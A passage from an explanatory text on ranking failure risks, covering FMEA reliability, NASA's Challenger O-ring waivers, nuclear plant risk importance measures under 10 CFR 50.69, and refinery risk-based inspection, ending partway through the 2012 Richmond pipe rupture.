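Even a sound formula is of limited use if the ranking depends on who does the analysis. To test this for *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber had two teams at the same hospital separately analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had only a minority of failures in common, and they often scored those differently.

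A small overlap suggests that both lists are incomplete. Suppose, as an invented example, that two teams list 50 failures each and 20 appear on both lists. Each team has found 40% of the failures that the other found. If the teams search independently, each has probably found about 40% of all the failures, which puts the total at 125. Together they have listed 80, so about 45 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because similar people tend to overlook similar things. An organisation that can afford two analyses could use this method to estimate how many failures its list lacks, which it could not do with only one.

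One comparison of two teams is weak evidence about FMECA in general. Engineers who start from a parts list will agree on what the parts are, and they often have measured failure rates, which hospital teams usually lack, but the engineers still have to judge β.

### NASA's Critical Items List

NASA carried out the first half of the procedure for the Shuttle and largely left out the second. Its engineers listed failure modes and classed each item by its worst-case effect. The National Research Council's audit, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), describes the system in detail.

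| Class | Worst-case effect |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Loss of life or vehicle from the failure of a single item |
| Criticality 1R | The same loss, but only if the redundant items all fail |
| Criticality 1S | The same loss, from a failure of ground support equipment |
| Criticality 2 and 2R | Loss of the mission, without and with redundancy |

Despite their name, these classes rank items only by the consequence of failure. A bolt that breaks once in a billion flights and a seal that leaks once in a hundred both belong in Criticality 1 if each failure could destroy the vehicle. *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, a chapter of the National Research Council's audit, points out that such a list is useful for drawing urgent attention to certain failures but doesn't establish how much each adds to the risk.

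NASA's policy was not to fly with critical items on board, so each one needed a waiver, according to the National Research Council. To get one, engineers wrote a "retention rationale", an argument for keeping the item as it was. The request went from the project office (Level III) to the Shuttle programme office in Houston (Level II) and then to headquarters (Level I).

### The solid rocket joint

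The Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported the month after the test that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't think the test proved that the opening would cause serious problems.

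The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R in November 1980. But according to the entry, the second ring lost compression once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether it would seal if the first ring failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the Shuttle programme, told investigators that he would have rated the joint Criticality 1 based on this wording. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers to change the rating to Criticality 1 on 17 December. The revised entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew.

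The waiver followed within about three months. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager in Houston, approved the change after a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. He did not convene the board that normally considered such requests. Michael Weeks signed the waiver for headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague said NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He recalled that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

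The new classification did little to change managers' minds. Lunney and Mulloy still believed the second ring would work unless small variations in the parts' dimensions added up in the worst way, an exception that wasn't in the Critical Items List. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. In February 1985, staff cut an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage to a single chart for a review at headquarters. The chart described the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had officially ruled more than two years earlier that the joint had none.

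By then hot gas was damaging the rings regularly. In April 1985 the first ring in a booster nozzle joint never sealed, and it lost 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice the maximum engineers had calculated. In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until somebody resolved the problem or explained why it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On 23 January 1986 staff at Marshall mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it didn't come up as an open constraint at the final readiness review. On 28 January, with the joint at about 31°F, the seals in the right booster failed and *Challenger* was lost with its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that any other part of the Shuttle had contributed.

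In the two-class model, the joint was a flagged step, so the accident doesn't count against the ranking's accuracy. The flaw got through because people who knew about it accepted it. The low miss rate for flagged steps, 5% in the earlier tables, applies only if a reviewer who finds a flaw holds up the plan until somebody fixes it. Finding a flaw and approving the plan anyway has the same effect as missing it, and closer study of the flagged step won't help.

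### What the waivers rested on

The Presidential Commission recommended an outside audit of NASA's safety reviews, and NASA asked the National Research Council to carry it out. The Council's committee found that waiver decisions depended almost entirely on the retention rationales, and that the engineers responsible for a design usually wrote them. Many stressed the evidence in the design's favour and played down the rest. The standard's four headings encourage a similar bias, since they cover reasons to accept a design but not reasons to reject it.

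The joint's December 1982 rationale shows how this worked. It cited 18 Shuttle motors that had fired without a leak or failure, in eight test firings and five flights, and 1,076 successful tests of joints on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket. The Shuttle motors' record was weak evidence, because a motor that failed 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 18 trials without a failure. The case therefore depended heavily on the Titan, but the rationale didn't discuss how the two joints differed. The insulation of adjoining Titan segments fitted tightly together and shielded the ring, while the Shuttle's rings took most of the pressure with only putty in front of them. The rationale also omitted the erosion that engineers had seen on the Titan and on the second Shuttle flight, as well as a failure in a burst test. Nobody updated it when later flights came back with damaged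 rings.

The National Research Council could find no documented, objective criteria for granting or refusing a waiver. The meetings its committee audited had no formal step for approving or rejecting one. A waiver seemed to go through if nobody raised a matter for further action, although NASA told the committee that the minutes recorded the approvals. A reviewer with doubts therefore had to speak up to prevent approval. NASA also waived an average of two launch commit criteria, the conditions for going ahead with a countdown, at every launch.

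NASA had a second method, hazard analysis, which was supposed to start from dangers to the whole vehicle and find what the part-by-part lists had overlooked. But in most of the cases the committee reviewed, safety staff had copied the retention rationales into the hazard reports, so the second review couldn't catch anything the first had missed. Some engineers thought the hazard analyses were redundant, and the committee felt they had been proved right.

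Missing data sometimes made an item look safer. There was evidence that cold affected the O-rings, but the people responsible considered it inconclusive and left it out of the rationale, so readers could assume that nothing pointed to a temperature problem. The committee considers a gap like this a reason for more tests if the decision depends on it.

Tests had already strongly suggested that cold O-rings might not seal the joint. In 1985, Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

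The flight record also suggested that cold made ring damage more likely, but only if the analysis included the flights without damage. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with ring damage, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the dividing line afterwards. But the joint was about to fly more than 20 degrees colder than on any earlier launch.

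### Twice as many critical items

At the time of the accident, the Critical Items List contained 2,369 items in classes 1 and 1R. By November 1987 NASA's estimate was 4,686, of which its review board had so far approved 2,148. The number rose because NASA had re-examined the whole vehicle under new rules, not because the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. The new rules extended the analysis to individual components, even identical ones, and added pressure vessels, which the old rules had excluded. In the turbomachinery of the main engines alone, the count rose from 8 to 67.

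Some of this growth came only from counting items more finely. Dividing one item into eight does not make a failure more likely. But the re-examination also found failure modes that earlier analysts had missed. These had been part of the hidden critical share, so flagging them was a real improvement.

The longer list still put a strain on senior managers. At ten minutes each, 4,686 items take 781 hours, or nearly 20 working weeks. If reviewers had been giving each item three units of effort and had to spread the same total over the longer list, the exponential rule implies that their miss rate on each item would rise from 5% to 22%. This estimate is too pessimistic for items that engineers had merely subdivided, because the smaller items take less time to check. But a cautious ranking, which flags more steps so that fewer critical ones go unchecked, still leaves less time for each flagged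 step.

### Equal consequences and unequal probabilities

In January 1987, in the first entry of the National Research Council's *Letter Reports to the Administrator of NASA and NASA Response*, the committee urged NASA to rank the items within the top classes by probability of failure. NASA managers tended to answer that all Criticality 1 and 1R items were by definition equally catastrophic and should be treated equally. In its audits, the committee saw that NASA did treat them equally.

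The National Research Council replied that equal treatment could itself be dangerous. Some of the items were extremely unlikely to fail, and others could fail with very little chance of the worst-case result. Time spent on those items left senior managers less time for the likeliest and most threatening failures. Reactor analysts, by comparison, concentrated on the few dozen accident sequences, out of several million, that made up most of the risk. Koopman's rule supports the committee's argument, since it calls for more effort on the likelier of two equally harmful failures.

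The committee had evidence that the worst case was often unlikely. Before the accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the Orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, and none had led to the predicted worst-case effect. NASA classified such items as if a failure were certain to cause the worst case (β = 1). If those 56 failures were a fair sample, the average β was probably below about 5%.

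This kind of evidence needs care, because managers had reasoned about the O-rings in much the same way. Shuttles repeatedly returned with damaged rings but no disaster, and managers took this as a sign that the joint had a margin of safety. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, called it "a kind of Russian roulette". An average over 56 failures of many kinds may show how a large group of items behaves, but it is a poor guide to one joint whose chance of failing depends on the weather.

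NASA's equal treatment of Criticality 1 items can also be defended, since it at least protected the joint from a low ranking. A ranking by probability is only as good as the estimates behind it, and in 1983 the managers considered the booster one of the least worrying parts of the Shuttle. If they had ranked the items by their own judgment of probability, they might well have put the joint near the bottom.

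The harm from a bad ranking depends on how much attention the lowest-ranked items still get. Suppose that 100 of the 2,369 items carry 90% of the risk, and that reviewers have an average of one unit of effort per item. Dividing the effort equally leaves 37% of the risk. If the reviewers know which 100 items matter, Koopman's rule gives those about 6.1 units each and the others 0.8, which leaves only 5%. If they divide their effort the same way but put all 100 dangerous items in the lower group, 46% remains. Compared with equal division, a perfect ranking therefore removes another 32 percentage points of the risk, and the worst possible ranking leaves 9 more. That loss would be far greater if the reviewers ignored the lower group entirely. The committee's proposal had a similar safeguard, since headquarters would concentrate on the highest-priority items while Levels II and III evaluated the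 rest in detail.

NASA accepted part of the advice. It compared five ways of setting priorities and in June 1987 issued instructions for one, the Critical Item Risk Assessment, which relied mostly on qualitative judgments. Each project manager was to name the 20 items that posed the greatest risk to the programme. The committee worried that the measures of probability were ambiguous and that the exercise would run alongside preparations for the next flight without necessarily affecting them. In reply to the National Research Council, NASA's administrator said the agency was also hiring two outside firms to try probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from the nuclear industry, on two Shuttle subsystems.

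## Nuclear plants: ranking components by their share of risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which NASA borrowed from the nuclear industry after the *Challenger* accident, starts from a possible accident, whereas an FMECA starts from the failure of a single part. Analysts choose an outcome, which at a nuclear plant is usually damage to the reactor core, and work out which combinations of failures could cause it and how likely each combination is. They can then calculate how much of the total risk depends on each part and rank the parts accordingly. Since 2004 a US rule, 10 CFR 50.69, has let reactor operators use these rankings to relax the strictest quality controls on low-ranked parts.

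### Accident sequences and core damage frequency

An accident sequence starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and continues with the failure of each system that should have dealt with it. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water. Five other systems could replace it, with failure probabilities of 95% (for a pump designed for another job), 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%. The core overheats only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.3%.

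If the normal supply failed once in ten years, this sequence would damage the core about 0.0003 times a year. The plant's *core damage frequency* is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences. Analysts also estimate the *large early release frequency*, which counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

### Two measures of a part's importance

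Let F be the core damage frequency, F₀ what it would be if a certain part could never fail, and F₁ what it would be if that part had already failed. The *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the risk that involves the part's failure:

FV = (F − F₀) / F

The *risk achievement worth* is the factor by which the risk would rise if the part were out of action:

RAW = F₁ / F

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years. The backup system takes water from one tank through one valve, and either of two pumps can deliver it. When the plant needs them, the tank fails with probability 0.000005, the valve with probability 0.002 and each pump with probability 0.001. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.001², or 0.000001. Leaving out the tiny chance that several of these failures coincide, the core damage frequency is

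0.01 × (0.002 + 0.000005 + 0.000001) = 0.00002006 per year

or about one accident in 50,000 years. If one pump could never fail, the last term would vanish, so the pump's FV is 0.000001/0.002006, or 0.05%. If one pump had already failed, the plant would depend on the other, so the pump's RAW is (0.002 + 0.000005 + 0.001)/0.002006, or 1.5.

| Part | Probability of failure | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
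| Valve | 0.002 | 99.7% | 500 |
| Tank | 0.000005 | 0.25% | 500 |
| Either pump | 0.001 | 0.05% | 1.5 |
| Both pumps together | 0.000001 | 0.05% | 500 |

FV measures criticality, because it combines the probability of a failure with its consequence. RAW depends almost entirely on consequence, because it is calculated as if the component had already failed. The tank has a high RAW but a low FV, only because it almost never fails. Someone who looked only at FV might inspect the tank less, and could lose the reliability that keeps its FV low.

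Operators choose thresholds to turn these numbers into categories. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives one set as an example in its letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). A part ranks high if its FV is above 0.5% and its RAW is above 2, or if its FV is above 10%, or if its RAW is above 100. By that standard, the valve and the tank rank high and each pump ranks low, although losing both pumps would be as bad as losing the valve.

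### How few sequences carry the risk

According to the National Research Council's 1988 report on the Shuttle, analysts of a modern nuclear plant typically identify several million sequences that could lead to a meltdown, but only 20 to 50 contribute significantly to the risk. Five to ten of those account for 90% of it. If the risk followed the 80/20 rule, the top ten of three million sequences would account for only about 17%.

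These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the Council offered them as an illustration for NASA and cited no study. They also count sequences rather than parts. There are millions of sequences because analysts combine the same parts in many ways, and most combinations need several unlikely failures at once. The number of important parts is therefore a better guide to how much work the reviewer has, and it is probably still small. If the 50 leading sequences involve at most five parts each, they involve no more than 250 parts.

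Redundancy helps explain the pattern. In the decay formula, every added step is another way for the plan to fail. A backup pump is an added part too, but its failure matters only if the other pump also fails, so adding it makes the plant safer. This works only if the backups don't all fail for the same reason.

A PRA may also identify the main risks without measuring the total risk well. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the risk assessment of the Indian Point plant in New York. According to GAO's *Response to Specific Questions on the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), the assessment identified the dominant contributors to risk but not its precise level, because of uncertainties in the data, models and assumptions. An error that doubles the estimate for every accident sequence leaves the ranking unchanged, but leaving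 out a whole class of accidents, such as fires, can change it completely.

### From South Texas to a national rule

American regulators had long sorted parts without calculating their share of the risk. They chose a set of accidents that every plant must withstand, and called the parts needed to withstand them "safety-related". These parts had to receive *special treatment*, including extra tests, detailed records, qualified staff and independent oversight. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, investigators recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and in 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using it wherever the methods and data were good enough.

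That year the company that ran the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, began planning a quality programme that would match the controls on each part to its importance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes the programme's categories. High-ranking safety-related parts kept the full set of controls, and low-ranking ones got a basic set. A middle group contained parts that, like the tank in the example, were very reliable but would raise the risk sharply if they failed. For these, the company kept full controls on the attributes that made them reliable and applied basic controls to their other attributes. It also extended some controls to important parts that regulators had never classed as safety-related.

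The company expected to save money and argued that the plant would also become safer. Callan (1997), in *Graded Quality Assurance/Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan for the South Texas Project*, acknowledged that nobody could realistically estimate the change in risk, and relied on closer monitoring of the parts' performance to make up for the reduced controls. At that point the company had ranked the parts of only three systems: radiation monitoring, essential cooling water and the diesel generators. The NRC approved the programme in November 1997.

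The savings were disappointing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) explains that the company ranked many parts low, but other rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment still applied to them. So a replacement for a low-ranked part had to meet most of the old requirements. In July 1999 the company asked for an exemption from many of these rules, and the NRC granted it in August 2001. This experience was a main reason the NRC wrote 10 CFR 50.69, which it issued in November 2004.

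Operators can choose whether to use the rule. Those that do must sort their parts into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| | Important to safety according to the new ranking | Low importance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related under the old rules | RISC-1: special treatment continues | RISC-3: lighter, more flexible treatment |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: treatment must support the performance that the PRA assumes | RISC-4: no new requirements |

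Most of the savings come from RISC-3. A part in that class must still be able to work in the heat, radiation or shaking of an accident, but the operator needs only "reasonable confidence" that it can and no longer has to prove it with a formal qualification test. Some companies thought that switching a pump on, or opening and closing a valve, would provide that confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, because experience had shown that parts could pass such tests and still be unable to work under accident conditions.

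The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* requires a panel to decide each part's class, with the PRA as one input. The panel's members must between them have expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. They must also preserve *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. This protects parts that a ranking by core damage frequency would undervalue. For example, a containment building does little to prevent core damage, but it keeps radioactive material in if the core is damaged. Operators must therefore show that the containment will still work as a barrier before they move the parts that support it into RISC-3.

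### Unimportant alone, important together

In its letter of February 2000, four years before the final rule, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that the best basis for a decision was how it would affect the core damage frequency. Importance measures were a substitute when that effect was hard to calculate, as it was for special treatment. The committee saw three weaknesses in these measures.

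Analysts usually calculate importance for one part at a time, but a change in quality controls affects hundreds of parts together. In the example, each of the two pumps ranks low because the other backs it up, but this no longer holds if the same decision makes both pumps worse. Discarding small contributors one at a time can cause a similar problem. The National Research Council suggested to NASA that analysts could drop any failure scenario contributing less than 0.01% of the total risk, but ten thousand scenarios just under that limit would make up nearly all of the total.

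The NRC mainly addresses this by limiting the combined effect. Operators must show, with reasonable confidence, that lighter treatment of all the RISC-3 parts together would raise the core damage frequency only slightly. For parts in the PRA, they can do this by multiplying all the failure rates together, usually by a factor of 3 to 5, and recalculating the core damage frequency. A plant with a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 per year may add up to 1 in 100,000 per year, while a plant above that level may add only a tenth as much. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. Each limit covers the whole plant, including systems that the operator ranks years later, so it doesn't grow with the number of low-ranked parts.

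In the example, tripling the failure probability of both pumps makes a double failure nine times as likely. This raises the core damage frequency by only 0.4%, or 8 in 100 million per year, far below the limit. Suppose instead that the operator buys cheaper pumps from a single supplier, and one in ten pump failures has a cause that also disables the other pump. A double failure becomes about a hundred times as likely, and the core damage frequency rises by 5%, or 1 in a million per year, so ten such pairs would use up the plant's whole allowance.

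Shared causes are thus a bigger danger than a general decline in reliability, and they are harder to calculate. Operators have to consider them, but one industry commenter told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that probabilistic risk assessments rarely model shared causes that affect more than one system. The NRC therefore didn't rely on the calculation alone. It notes that RISC-3 parts can be important collectively, so operators must still inspect and test them. When a serious problem appears, the operator has to find its cause and prevent a repeat. Replacement metal parts must still meet the old standard for fracture toughness, since an earthquake could crack many brittle parts at once.

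Nobody knows in advance how much less reliable a part will become with lighter treatment, so the multiplier is a guess. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring operators to review their experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and to change the treatment or the ranking if failure rates approach the values they assumed in the calculation.

How well this works depends on how many similar parts a plant has. If the operator tests the two pumps monthly for three years, the expected number of failures is 0.07 at the old rate and 0.2 at triple the rate, so the operator would most likely see none in either case. With a hundred such pumps, the expected numbers are about 4 and 11, and the operator would probably see the difference. The accident record doesn't help, because even if a hundred reactors each used their full allowance of 1 in 100,000 per year, they would average one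 additional core damage accident in a thousand years.

### Missing accidents and arbitrary thresholds

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also objected that an incomplete PRA distorts the ranking, for example when it covers fires, human performance or shutdown periods poorly. Suppose the analysts of the invented plant left out a fire that happens once in a thousand years and disables both the normal cooling and the first pump, leaving only the second pump. Adding the fire to the model raises the second pump's FV from 0.05% to 4.4% and its RAW from 1.5 to 45, so the pump moves from the low category to the high one. In the incomplete model, it would have been part of the hidden critical share even if the analysts had applied the formulas correctly.

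The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only partly answered this objection. The PRA must pass a peer review, but it need only cover accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is at full power. State governments and public interest groups wanted the PRA to cover outside events and every operating mode as well, and wanted the NRC to review it. Industry commenters said that the other requirements already dealt with those risks, and the NRC kept the lower minimum. Operators must consider accidents outside the PRA in some other way, such as a qualitative assessment. The NRC expected this to be cautious, because its guidance for those accidents tends to put parts into the two important classes. That costs operators money, which gives them a reason to extend the PRA.

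Finally, the committee complained that the thresholds were arbitrary. Some operators gave more weight to RAW than to FV, the cut-off values differed, and nobody knew how these choices affected the core damage frequency. Some operators had adopted a method that doesn't use importance measures. It selects enough parts to guarantee working routes to a safe outcome, and the committee thought it might protect defence in depth better.

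The final rule sets no thresholds for either measure. The NRC reviews each operator's ranking process once, before the operator can use it, and admits that this takes a good deal of engineering judgment. The limit on added risk best addresses the objection. If a badly chosen threshold puts too many important parts in RISC-3, the combined calculation should show an unacceptable increase in risk, provided the model includes those parts and their shared causes of failure. Regulators also chose a round number for this limit, but it applies to the risk directly rather than to a proxy.

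The committee cared most about the panel. It wanted members to know the ranking method's limitations and to see how the results changed under other methods. This advice is sensible, given that two hospital teams agreed on little when they analysed the same process. Members of a reactor panel have less room to disagree because they start from a common parts list and a calculation.

### Pipes and tanks: ranking by consequence alone

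Pipes, tanks and vessels are *passive* components that hold pressure. They rarely fail, partly because they are inspected and repaired, so failure data are scarce. *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (Biro, Circle and colleagues, 2025), which NRC staff completed in July 2025, describes how operators have ranked these components and approves a newer method.

Until then, every operator that had applied to use 10 CFR 50.69 relied on a method that the NRC first approved in 2009 for Arkansas Nuclear One. Analysts assume that a part has ruptured and estimate the chance that core damage follows. If that chance is more than 1 in 10,000, the part ranks high, however unlikely the rupture is. Checks for defence in depth can also move a part into the high class.

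The method ignores the frequency of ruptures because quality controls affect that frequency. If the ranking included it, a pipe might rank low only because inspectors had kept it sound, and the low rank could then lead to relaxed inspections. Relaxed inspections may make a pipe more likely to break, but they don't change what happens when it breaks, so its rank under this method remains correct. FV, however, depends on how likely a component is to fail. If the tank in the example became a hundred times as likely to fail, its FV would rise from 0.25% to 20%.

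This method ranks parts by consequence alone, so too many rank high. In trials of an earlier method that did the same, almost all passive equipment ranked high. The operator then gains little from the ranking, much as NASA's managers gained little from a list of thousands of equally "critical" items.

The newer method comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. It begins with a fixed list of parts that always rank high, including the boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water and the tanks that supply emergency cooling. EPRI compiled the list from experience at existing plants. The operator then uses the plant's own PRA to look for exceptions, and any part that exceeds at least one of four thresholds also ranks high. The remaining passive parts provisionally rank low.

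| Measure | Arkansas method | EPRI method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of core damage if the part ruptures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a large early release if the part ruptures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Core damage frequency due to the part | not used | 1 in a million per year |
| Large early release frequency due to the part | not used | 1 in 10 million per year |

EPRI thus loosened the consequence thresholds a hundredfold and brought rupture frequency back into the ranking. A pipe that ruptures once in 100,000 years, with a 1 in 200 chance of core damage if it does, ranks high under the Arkansas method. It can rank low under the EPRI thresholds because it adds only 5 in 100 million per year to the core damage frequency. But the low rank now depends on the pipe remaining as sound as before. If it became more than 20 times as likely to rupture, it would belong in the high class.

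Biro and colleagues accept that the new thresholds are less cautious, and describe several safeguards. Operators must have strong programmes against corrosion and erosion and keep the PRA up to date. They must also triple the rupture rates of the low-ranked parts in the PRA and recalculate the total risk. The NRC staff were sceptical of this last step. The factor of 3 comes from experience with moving parts such as pumps, and nobody had a technical basis for estimating how much more often pipes would fail under lighter treatment. Because ruptures are rare, one or two could push the measured rate for a type of pipe above the assumed value.

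The staff approved the method anyway, and said their approval didn't depend on the factor of 3. They expected operators to keep replacing most parts with physically identical ones, and thought it unlikely that rupture rates would rise by several orders of magnitude. Their own calculations suggested that most plants would stay within the risk guidelines even if the risk from flooding tripled. They declined to approve the factor of 3 for passive parts in general.

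The fixed list identifies most of the high-risk parts. When the staff audited the method against data from a variety of plant designs, the search for exceptions added nothing to the list, although the staff knew of an earlier case that the search would have caught, involving steam pipe welds at the Palisades plant in Michigan. The audit also showed that many parts that ranked high under the Arkansas method could have ranked low under the draft list. These parts were in areas where a burst pipe could cause a serious flood, and if any one of them failed, the chance of core damage was more than 1 in 10,000. EPRI's draft thresholds would have missed them too. EPRI then revised two items on the list so that operators would have to take flooding into account.

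The auditors found these parts because they could compare the new ranking with a more cautious one. A list built from experience with old plants is also less reliable the more a new plant differs from them. The approval therefore covers the kinds of reactors that EPRI studied, and the operator of a water-cooled reactor licensed after 2018 would have to show that the same list works for its design.

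## Refineries: inspecting the equipment that carries the most risk

An oil refinery, like a nuclear plant, has thousands of pipes and vessels that must hold their contents under pressure. Corrosion thins their walls in service, and inspectors can measure how much metal is left. Refiners can therefore update their estimates of how likely each piece of equipment is to fail, and decide what to inspect next by ranking the equipment on both the probability and the consequences of failure. This practice is called risk-based inspection. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, sets out the principles in API 580 and the calculations in API 581.

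### How risk sets the date of the next inspection

In API 581, a failure is a leak or rupture that lets the contents escape. Risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequence, as API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) explains. John Reynolds, a Shell engineer who helped to lead API's work on the method, described how to estimate the probability while the method was still in development. Reynolds (1995), in *Risk-Based Inspection Improves Safety of Pressure Equipment*, gives the formula

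probability of failure = generic failure frequency × equipment factor × management factor

The generic frequency comes from failure records for that type of equipment. The equipment factor adjusts it for the quality of past inspections and for damage mechanisms such as corrosion and cracking. The management factor reflects how well the plant manages safety overall. To assess the consequences of a failure, analysts consider four hole sizes, from a quarter-inch leak to a full rupture, and estimate how much of the plant a fire or explosion would destroy. They can also include injuries, lost production and pollution.

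Two invented vessels each have a generic failure frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year and a management factor of 1. Vessel A holds propane, and vessel B holds a heavy oil that is harder to ignite. Corrosion doubles each vessel's equipment factor every four years. The refinery's limit for any one vessel is an expected loss of 7.5 square feet of plant per year.

| | Vessel A | Vessel B |
|---|---|---|
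| Equipment factor now | 5 | 20 |
| Probability of failure per year | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| Area a failure would destroy (sq ft) | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Risk now (sq ft per year) | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Years until the risk reaches the limit | 4 | 9 |

Vessel B is four times as likely to fail as vessel A, so a schedule based on condition alone would put it first. A schedule based on risk puts vessel A first, because its failure would destroy ten times as much. In 1993, refiners could set priorities only by condition, according to *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (Kaley, 2025).

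When inspectors open vessel A in four years, its equipment factor should be 10. If they find less corrosion than expected and lower the factor to 4, the next inspection is due about five years later. If they find more and raise it to 15, the risk is 11.25 and the refinery has to act. It can repair the vessel or reduce the consequence of a leak, for instance with valves that cut off the propane supply.

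API stresses that inspection reduces uncertainty about how much damage there is but doesn't itself reduce the risk. The calculated risk can therefore fall even though the vessel hasn't changed, which is reasonable if the measurements represent the whole vessel. If a vessel is about to fail and inspectors measure only its sound parts, the calculation will postpone its next inspection.

### Evidence for the 80/20 rule

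API justifies the method with the premise that, in most plants, a small share of a unit's equipment carries a large share of its risk, but gives no figures. Reynolds puts 80% of the risk in 20% of the equipment, but only in a 600-item example that he labels a "hypothetical case".

He also cites a record of 170 large property losses over thirty years. Mechanical failure caused more than half of them, and pressure equipment accounted for more than 80% of those. These figures are a good reason to inspect pressure equipment, but they don't show whether a small part of it caused most of the losses. A refinery's risk ranking can't settle this either, because any concentration of risk it shows comes partly from the model's assumptions. A fair test would compare the rankings with the leaks that followed. Reynolds wanted the industry to build a database of failures, which would make such a test possible.

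Better evidence comes from an inspection Chevron carried out after a pipe burst at its refinery in Richmond, California. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reports that the company checked 4,600 components and found four that were corroding faster than the pipe next to them. That is fewer than one in a thousand, a far stronger concentration than 80/20, although it covers only unusual corrosion, not overall risk. The finding supports API's premise but is less encouraging for triage, because Chevron hadn't known about any of the four.

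By 2025, people who worked with risk-based inspection were describing its limits. Kaley, who took part in API's work, credits it with greatly reducing leaks over thirty years. The effect is hard to isolate because federal process safety rules arrived at about the same time. She adds that unexpected leaks continue, and recommends retiring API 581's "semi-quantitative" method. The method's sponsors had settled for simplified estimates in the early 1990s because they thought computers weren't powerful enough for a full calculation. Gul (2025), in *Statistical Risk-Based Inspection*, says the method is difficult in practice because of the volume of data, the variety of methods and the need for experts from several fields. He also warns that estimates of a vessel's remaining life will be wrong if corrosion is faster than expected.

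More computing power would help with some of these problems, but it would have done little to prevent the two accidents below, because the refineries had no current measurements of the parts that failed.

### One line, two kinds of steel

Refiners divide their piping into *circuits*. The pipes in a circuit carry similar fluids and are supposed to be made of the same material, so they should corrode in the same way. Inspectors measure the pipe wall's thickness at fixed points and treat the readings as representative of the circuit. The Richmond reports and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) describe circuits in which one part differed from the parts next to it.

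| | Richmond, 2012 | Philadelphia, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Part that failed | 52-inch length of pipe | Elbow |
| Its composition | 0.01% silicon | 2.58% nickel and copper |
| Composition of adjacent parts | 0.16% silicon | 0.02% to 0.03% nickel and copper |
| Original wall thickness | 0.322 inches | 0.322 inches |
| Thinnest point after the failure | 0.03 inches | 0.011 inches |
| Measuring points on the line | 19 | 141 |
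| Measuring points on the failed part | 0 | 0 |

### Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012 the Richmond pipe burst while carrying light gas oil at about 640°F. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire two minutes after the release. All of them escaped, and six people suffered minor injuries during the accident and the response. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

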